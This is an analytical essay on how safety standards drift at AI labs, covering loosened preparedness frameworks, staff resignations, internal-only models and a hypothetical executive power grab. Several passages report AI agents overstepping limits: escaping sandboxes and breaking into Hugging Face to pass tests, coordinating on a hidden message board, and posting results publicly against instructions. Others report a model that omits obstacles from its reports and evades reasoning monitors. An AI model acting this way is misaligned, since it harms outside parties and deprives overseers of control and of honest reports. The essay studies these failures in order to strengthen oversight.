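But in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months. OpenAI can truthfully describe months of testing even if its most important tests took days. The outside testers looked for many kinds of misbehavior in versions from different stages of training, while the week reportedly went to the catastrophic-risk tests that OpenAI had promised in its safety framework five months earlier.

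In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one said it had taken two months to discover some of its dangerous capabilities. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

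Some invented numbers show how much automation would have to speed up testing to make up for a shorter review. Suppose a dangerous capability has the same chance of turning up on each day of testing, and testers take 60 days on average to find it. Six months of testing would find it about 95% of the time, and one week only about 11% of the time. If automation made each day ten times as productive, a week would find it about 69% of the time. To match six months of testing in a week, automation would have to make each day about 26 times as productive. Automated tests also work best on dangers that somebody has already thought to look for, which may not include a capability that surprises testers after two months.

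The fall from six months to days overstates the change in one respect, because GPT-4o may have needed less testing than GPT-4. GPT-4 was a large advance that few people understood, whereas GPT-4o was roughly as capable as models OpenAI had already released. This explanation is weaker for the models in the Financial Times report, which were more capable than their predecessors. Both newspapers relied partly on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not published how many days it spent on each review, so employees and outsiders have no simple record to check.

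### When the rules change

Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its safety framework. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. It would still do slower, expert-led work to check that those tests measured the right things. Testing in days thus became part of the official process, and someone who joined OpenAI that summer might never have heard that GPT-4 was tested for six months.

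Parts of the revision made the rules stricter or clearer. OpenAI added detailed reports on safeguards and named new dangers to study, such as models that deliberately do badly on tests. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies covered it. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarizes the first version, from December 2023, as limiting release and development according to a model's risk level. That version had four levels, and the 2025 framework has two.

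Under the most contested addition, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on its own models prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

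Two companies that both followed this clause could not keep lowering each other's standards indefinitely, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But OpenAI's standard could fall until it was just above that of the least careful company, which may have made no commitments. OpenAI would also judge the extra risk against a world that the rival had already made more dangerous, so the baseline risk would rise with each release.

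OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. Rivals can also affect its decisions in another way, because the advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models already in use when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this affects the group's judgment.

OpenAI began to change the rules again when a model neared Critical, the framework's highest danger level. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and said the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its Astra model was close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI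 had added monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20%. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. The company released GPT-6 Astra the same month.

OpenAI had said it would write these safeguards later, and it may have needed to see what a Critical model could do before specifying them. But people who set a safety standard when a finished model is up for approval know which standard would let them launch it. If OpenAI had written the standard a year earlier, nobody could have tailored it to Astra.

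Anthropic made a larger change to its rules. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training or delay release if its models outgrew its ability to apply the required safety measures. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

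That argument may be right, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. One difference by 2026 was that its models were much closer to the point where the promise would be hard to keep. A promise to pause is easy to keep while no model comes near the limit, so a company's record in the first few years gives staff little evidence of whether it will keep the promise later.

Anthropic partly replaced the pledge with a roadmap of dated goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of each goal after the company completes or changes it. One goal, set in February 2026 and due by January 2027, was to build an internal method for bypassing the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the attempts of all the outsiders it paid to try. Anthropic reported finishing it in October. The company also plans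 a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic now have separate documents for regulators. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as an application of parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements, and says its internal practices go further than the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for writing one framework for California law and keeping another "for real". He worries that a company can meet a requirement to assess risks without taking the exercise seriously. Commitments that go beyond what the law requires are also the easiest for companies to abandon.

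### Staff who left

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his explanation that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before reaching what he called a breaking point. Fortune (2025) quoted his "shiny products" remark again when another safety researcher left.

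Two researchers who resigned in February 2026 also described gradual pressure. According to Tech Brew (2026), Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic said he had constantly felt pressure "to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected it to abandon those promises as the business came to depend on advertising. She judged the first step by where it might lead, which is one way to recognize gradual change when each step looks small.

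Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over objections to the whole enterprise. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of what he wrote and kept their jobs. Marks said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Evidently, staff at Anthropic could see the danger and say so publicly without stopping the work.

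David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like airports and nuclear plants, where one human error does not cause a disaster. In passages reproduced by the newsletter thezvi, he added that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping planes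 or reactors safe.

Robinson gave a recent example of weak protection. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model during a training run but did not shut it down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. The article also reports that on September 10, less than a month before the essay appeared, he was advertising for someone to edit safety reports with him.

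OpenAI replied that it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. A spokesperson told The Indian Express that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment as "a massive success". Roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this by releasing models and seeing what happened.

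That defense works for mistakes that a company can see and recover from. Miles Brundage, who regretted having helped spread the idea of iterative deployment, made a narrower objection. He agreed that companies should learn what they can only learn from experience, but said the term had become an excuse for releasing products with known flaws. Companies ship faster that way, but nobody learns much from it.

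Joshua Achiam, who had worked with Robinson at OpenAI, called Robinson's central criticism "substantial and correct". Achiam thought practices adequate for the models of 2025 were no longer enough. Robinson likewise said OpenAI now needed outside expertise that it hadn't needed before, because its systems had become far more dangerous in six months.

On this view, OpenAI need not have loosened anything, because an unchanged practice can become unsafe as models grow more powerful. An employee who compared the latest review with one from a year earlier might find the same tests and approvals and feel reassured. A fixed reference for safety reviews therefore has to include both the steps the company will follow and how much danger it will tolerate.

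Leike, Sharma and Robinson described changes that built up over time, Hitzig left over one decision because of what she expected to follow it, and Coxon objected to the race as a whole. None of them said they left because of one shortened or skipped review. Their statements show that some insiders recognize gradual change, but not how many do, because colleagues who have become used to faster reviews have no reason to resign and write about it.

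Robinson recognized the problem but did not think he could fix it from inside. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. In a passage quoted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he wrote that his colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices. Production pressure left them little time to reconsider how they worked, even when someone could see what was wrong.

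OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni and his two colleagues may have made others more careful about speaking. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said that what the company had told people about their dismissals had weakened its habit of open disagreement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that its staff debate safety every day. Employees who cannot see the evidence cannot be sure which account is true, and that uncertainty alone might discourage some of them from objecting to a rushed review.

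### Reviews that stopped a launch

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of internal test results. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The cancellation is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's safety reviews have become a formality.

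OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. OpenAI has since proposed common standards so that more careful companies are not at a disadvantage.

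The pauses and the canceled release came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, that it had strengthened its requirements since then. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Staff also prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

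This moves the burden of proof back toward the people who want to launch. The announcement is less reassuring where it says that OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, that group received a report on every covered model before release. OpenAI may only have meant that smaller decisions during research don't need the group's attention, but an employee could reasonably ask whether the older rule still holds.

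GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, tests whether the higher standard lasted. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. Poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

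The results Mowshowitz quotes compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last model OpenAI released, so they do not show whether OpenAI fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than the canceled one. Comparing each model with the previous release also means the standard can change every time. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models pose harder problems and are better at recognizing when they are being tested.

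Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It said it would use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delays costly and said no safety or security problem had prompted them.

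A company that waits without being forced to by an accident gives better evidence of caution than one that stops after a break-in. Still, outsiders can't easily judge how much a company gives up by waiting. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, and that the company had faced growing criticism from AI safety researchers and advocates it once counted as allies.

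Amodei has not restored the 2023 pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 pledge depended on written conditions that employees could check. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would discover that he was wrong.

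| Date | Change | Direction | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI builds automated tests into its review process | Faster | More frequent releases |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds the clause on rivals | Looser, with conditions | A rival's release can raise the risk whatever OpenAI does |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds detailed reports on safeguards | Stricter | Lessons from testing and outside experts |
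| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser | Stopping alone could let less careful companies set the pace |
| November 2026 | OpenAI describes a safety review at every stage | Stricter | The Hugging Face incident |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training and general releases | Stricter | Safety work must keep up with development |

The companies made reviews faster or looser in response to rivals or the pace of releases, and made them stricter after safety findings, an accident or concern that safety work was falling behind. Under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for policy revisions, the looser or faster reviews fit drift and the stricter ones fit learning. Six changes are too few to be conclusive, and the reasons are the ones the companies gave. Still, they suggest that standards at these companies can move in both directions, and that a visible failure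 can make people reassess current practice. That effect can fade, since NASA lost Columbia in much the same way 17 years after Challenger.

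## Growing internal use of unreleased models

A safety review before public release comes too late for work that a company has already given to an unreleased model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, drew attention to this gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025. They predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first and might never release some of them.

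One reason companies use a model before release is to find its faults. Stix and colleagues add two commercial reasons. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company whose models could do research might gain more by using them for that than by selling access. It could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Releasing a model also lets rivals use it, which gives a company that is ahead a reason to hold back its best one. Safety concerns can also leave a model available only inside the company. OpenAI still had GPT-6.1 Astra after it shelved the model for safety reasons and the public lost access.

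Outsiders learn much of what they know about AI from released models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that customers, journalists, researchers and competitors all examine a public model, while a model used only inside the company gets no such scrutiny. Companies also use their internal models to build the next public ones, so decisions that outsiders cannot see affect how fast the technology advances.

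AI companies can therefore build up capabilities that only insiders see. Forethought lists exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three risk factors, and a leader who wanted it could begin by postponing a release. The delay would deny access to everyone outside the company, and there is usually a respectable reason for one.

### What companies have disclosed

Stix and colleagues found only scattered evidence of how long companies had kept models to themselves. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, in late 2022 but did not present it to the public until early 2024, a delay that Stix and colleagues praised as cautious. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be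 a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will not release any model it builds before then.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. METR estimated that the model could succeed about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying that this was near the upper end of what it could measure. People without access had to rely on what Anthropic, METR and the selected users told them.

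OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal-only model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. But OpenAI chooses which results to publish, and a proof reveals little about what else the model can do.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described what happened when staff used that model. It could work on its own for very long periods, and it kept trying when it met a restriction that would have stopped earlier models. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it got around the restrictions and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then let a limited group use the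 model again.

OpenAI's earlier safeguards checked the model's actions one at a time. The company found that "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its new monitor therefore reviews the entire sequence.

This account comes from OpenAI. On July 20, the company reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The same day, it linked its agents to a break-in at another company. Those agents were being tested and may have run on a different model, so the statement could be accurate, but it could still have given readers too favorable a view of OpenAI's internal models in general.

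Anthropic's figures on internal use are also self-reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more. Kwon and Casper cite an earlier statement by Dario Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code. The later figure of 80% is lower, so the two probably measure different things and cannot establish a trend. Neither figure shows how much of the code came from unreleased models.

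Code reviewers are among the people most likely to notice a strange change to a company's systems. If agents write three times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets a third of the attention it used to. A company under production pressure may decide that some changes need no human reviewer.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. METR was studying AI that acts on its own, but a company that could miss agents nobody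 had authorized might also miss agents that an executive had quietly started.

This evidence more strongly supports the claim that AI is doing more work inside companies than the claim that companies are holding models back for longer. No one outside the companies has a list of internal-only models and the dates staff began using them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on those models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do this, and they were looking for ways to pass tests they could not solve. Most of the activity came from a research model that was only available inside OpenAI.

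METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated through an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had received several earlier signals, which it set out in its technical report on the incident.

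| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July 5 alert were still unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
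| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another alert revealed unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 |

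The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of the response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone hid the board from them.

It is harder to tell whether staff had become used to such behavior. The advice on June 27 resembles the point in Vaughan's cycle where managers accept a risk and carry on, but OpenAI has not published the reasons for that advice. The warning may have seemed less alarming because the test was meant to find out whether agents could break into software, so signs of an intrusion could look like evidence that the test was working. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signals should have led to an earlier response.

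The test also had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had left some safeguards off to measure what the models could do. When it later added the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, models became more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

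The agents' behavior also bears on whether AI workers could replace human staff as a check on a leader. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. One hesitated because the target was outside its task, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents did not consistently question goals that other agents passed to them. An executive with real authority might find agents like these easier to direct than the employees they replaced.

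Outsiders have verified only part of this history. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and mostly examined the week from July 7 to July 13. Their assignment excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report, but they wrote that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The account of the missed signals in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI, which is still reviewing how it handled them.

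On June 27, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The company has since changed its rules for severe alerts, and responders must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

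### How uneventful use becomes an argument for looser safeguards

Most internal use of agents ends without an incident, and that record can make people less cautious. In a 2025 essay, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection in AI systems, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post named after Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about the danger before an attack caused serious financial damage.

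A good safety record can be misleading. Suppose an agent tries to do something harmful once in every 1,000 runs, and a human reviewer catches 19 out of 20 attempts. Harm then occurs about once in 20,000 runs, so a company has a 78% chance of getting through 5,000 runs without any. A manager who sees that record might conclude that the reviewer is unnecessary. Without the reviewer, the agent would cause harm about five times in the next 5,000 runs.

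The record was good because of the safeguard the manager wants to remove. If the company had also counted the attempts the reviewer caught, it would have found about five. The record is even weaker evidence about a new model or an agent with wider permissions.

OpenAI faced this kind of decision with its long-running model. It made the first version of its new monitoring system deliberately conservative, and after several weeks without a serious incident, it had adjusted it to interrupt work less often. OpenAI says it did this without weakening the safeguards. That may well be true, since people learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Employees could check the claim if they knew what the monitor had caught before and after each adjustment.

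A leader could also exploit this kind of drift. Once staff are used to agents that work for days with broad permissions and no named supervisor, another group of agents working for the leader would not stand out.

### What employees can see

An employee's chance of noticing misuse depends first on who has access to the model. Stix and colleagues describe three possibilities: the whole company, selected teams, or a few people such as the company's leaders. Narrow access makes theft and careless use less likely, but fewer people then know what the model can do. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so most of their colleagues had not seen firsthand how persistent it was.

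Two employees could use the same model name for systems that behave very differently. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Kwon and Casper add that one tested model can have many variants, each with its own training and permissions.

A variant may differ only in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues cite Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. At one point its system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this after the press reported it. Outsiders could notice the instruction because Grok was a public product. If an internal-only model had a similar instruction, probably only the people who could read its system prompt would find out.

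Records help only if the right person reads them. The monitor OpenAI described in July can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model should continue. This protects an honest user from a misbehaving model, but it would not stop a user who wanted the misbehavior. The alerts OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident go to researchers and security engineers, so they are better suited to catching such a user. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether those people could also see or stop a session started by a senior executive.

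Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a system card before they start using a model internally, and share the card with cleared employees and government agencies. Those employees would then know the model exists and could ask who is using it.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to regulate internal use. The table summarizes Kwon and Casper's analysis of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models.

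| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is internal use covered? | Yes | Yes | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| What do regulators receive? | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | The same | A general description of the company's safety process, and detailed reports on models it places on the market |
| How soon must companies report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The code requires reports throughout a model's life |
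| Who decides whether a change to a model is big enough to report or reassess? | The company | The company | The company |

The two state laws require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Companies must review those assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively". A model might move from experiments into daily work without anyone deciding that extensive use had begun.

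European law exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a company using AI to speed up product development would not qualify for this exemption, but nobody has tested their reading. It is also unclear how much European regulators would learn. A general-purpose model may count as "placed on the market" once a company builds it into a system for its own use, which could make a detailed report compulsory. Elsewhere in their paper, however, Kwon and Casper assume that regulators would receive only a general description of the company's process.

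The last row of the table describes a baseline that moves without the company breaking the law. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, with new training, tools and connections to other software. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change to be minor, none would have required a new disclosure. The eventual quarterly summary would give regulators the company's description without the underlying test results, and they have no independent way to check it.

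New York requires large developers to register with the state, so regulators will know which companies to question, but not which internal models they have. California has no register, but SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers and gives them an anonymous channel inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. These provisions cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovered that one executive had sole use of a powerful model might not qualify. The company might not have to mention the arrangement in its quarterly summary either, because the summary covers catastrophic risks, not who controls the model.

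## Whether any single step would alarm staff

One executive could gain sole use of a powerful model through several smaller changes, each seen by different employees. In a hypothetical example, a company with 900 staff makes six such changes over eighteen months. At the start, everyone can read the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Nobody uses a new model until the tests end, and a review team approves each use. Executives have the same model as everyone else, the company records what people ask the model, and the auditors report to a committee of the board.

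| Change | Stated reason | Who sees it | Beside the previous change | Beside the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 40 people receive test results | A rival obtained a leaked copy | All 900 staff | No earlier change to compare | Most staff no longer know what new models can do |
| Staff use new models before the tests end | Daily use reveals faults that tests miss | 300 engineers | Few people were reading the results anyway | People rely on models whose dangers nobody has measured |
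| The chief executive can exempt urgent work from review | A security flaw could not wait for the weekly meeting | 12 reviewers and the teams with exemptions | Staff already use untested models, so review seems less important | One person can waive a rule that applied to everyone |
| Executives get a model that refuses fewer requests | The usual model won't discuss how criminals might attack the company | The executives and five engineers | One more exemption | The people with the most authority have the fewest limits |
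| The company stops recording how executives use that model | The records contain legal advice | The executives, a lawyer and two engineers | It solves a privacy problem that the new model created | Nobody can check later what the executives did |
| The auditors report to the chief executive | The board committee meets only four times a year | Six auditors and four committee members | The auditors had few records left to examine | The chief executive controls the people who check executives |

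Each change makes the next one easier to defend. When only 40 people receive the test results, everyone else has less reason to wait for them, and once executives have their own model, its records become a legal problem. An honest chief executive could make all six changes for the stated reasons. But afterward, the chief executive can use an untested model that rarely refuses, leave no record and supervise the auditors who might have asked about it.

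If each of the six original safeguards independently had a 50% chance of stopping or exposing an attempt to misuse a new model, about 1.6% of attempts would get past all six. Each change removes one safeguard and so would double that share, to 12.5% after the third change, 50% after the fifth and 100% after the sixth. The first change would add less than two percentage points, and the last would add 50.

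The whole staff sees the first change, which does the least damage, but only about ten people outside the executive suite see the last. Fewer people see the later changes because those changes concern the executives' own tools and supervision, which few people at a real company would see either.

The last two changes are the most likely to alarm someone. The lawyer could ask why the company doesn't keep a sealed copy of the records for the board to open. The auditors have an outside standard, because their profession expects internal auditors to report to the board. Putting them under the person they audit is a change in kind, like the learner's demand for release at 150 volts. But if the auditors didn't know about the executives' model, they might still treat the change as a dispute about reporting lines.

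The same comparison problem affects real decisions. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but argued that they fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Someone who had forgotten that promise would see the agreements only as an improvement.

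### Whether a power grab needs an unmistakable act

Someone who trusts staff to stop a power grab could accept all of this and still argue that six administrative changes do not give anyone control of a country. The leader would eventually have to do something that nobody could mistake for ordinary business, such as defying a court, breaking into government systems or training a model to obey one person. Employees who had let the smaller changes pass would then refuse to help.

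This argument depends on the leader needing employees for the decisive act and on those employees understanding what they are doing. Either condition can fail if the leader divides the work or gives a false reason for it. The argument also requires enough employees to refuse, though some might support the leader or expect to be alone in objecting.

The opposing argument is that AI systems could perform the decisive act, so employees would see only harmless preparations. In Kastner's scenario, for example, the chief executive needs a few people to grant him access, and AI does the rest. For this to work, the AI must be skilled enough to succeed, reliable enough to trust with a secret and willing to follow criminal instructions, and the company's monitoring must miss what it is doing.

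Those conditions are hard to meet. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and one refusal or mistake at a critical point could expose a plot. Courts, rival companies and the armed forces might also notice and resist the decisive act, even if the company's employees did not anticipate it. Outsiders would then have stopped the power grab, but the staff would still have failed to recognize it.

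A leader might also gain power without any decisive act. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website suggested that a leader could use less drastic means than making an AI fully loyal, such as privileged access or a slight bias in the document that sets out how a model should behave. Staff who were watching for an order to build a secretly loyal AI would miss both of these.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the leader still needs employees when he or she does something that is unmistakably a power grab. If so, employees can refuse to help. But if the leader's last request to them comes earlier, they will understand too late to refuse. That request might look like routine administration, such as asking for access to a training system. It is likely to come earlier as AI takes over more of the work.

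The number of people a leader needs may matter as much as their courage. As a made-up example, if an unmistakable act needed 50 employees, and each independently had a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. If it needed only three, the chance would be 27%. If those three saw only a seemingly harmless preparation, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance would fall to 3%. These figures are only illustrations, because real employees influence one another.

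### When staff at Google and OpenAI reacted

Nobody has observed a power grab at an AI company, but staff have reacted strongly to other decisions. In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the US Department of Defense. Google gave up the contract after staff signed a petition, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent*. The project had a name, a customer and an obvious connection to warfare, so employees could explain their objection in a sentence. This supports the view that staff will refuse to take part in something they clearly recognize as wrong, although the Google employees were objecting to lawful work, not a seizure of power.

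Their victory did not last. Google later loosened its limits on military AI and signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its models for any lawful government purpose. Lebanon24's *واشنطن بوست* reports that in 2024 Google fired employees who had protested inside its offices against its work with Israel. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI still signed a letter in March 2026 against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so employees had not simply grown used to military work. Staff seem to have kept their ability to recognize alarming steps better than their power to change the company's decisions.

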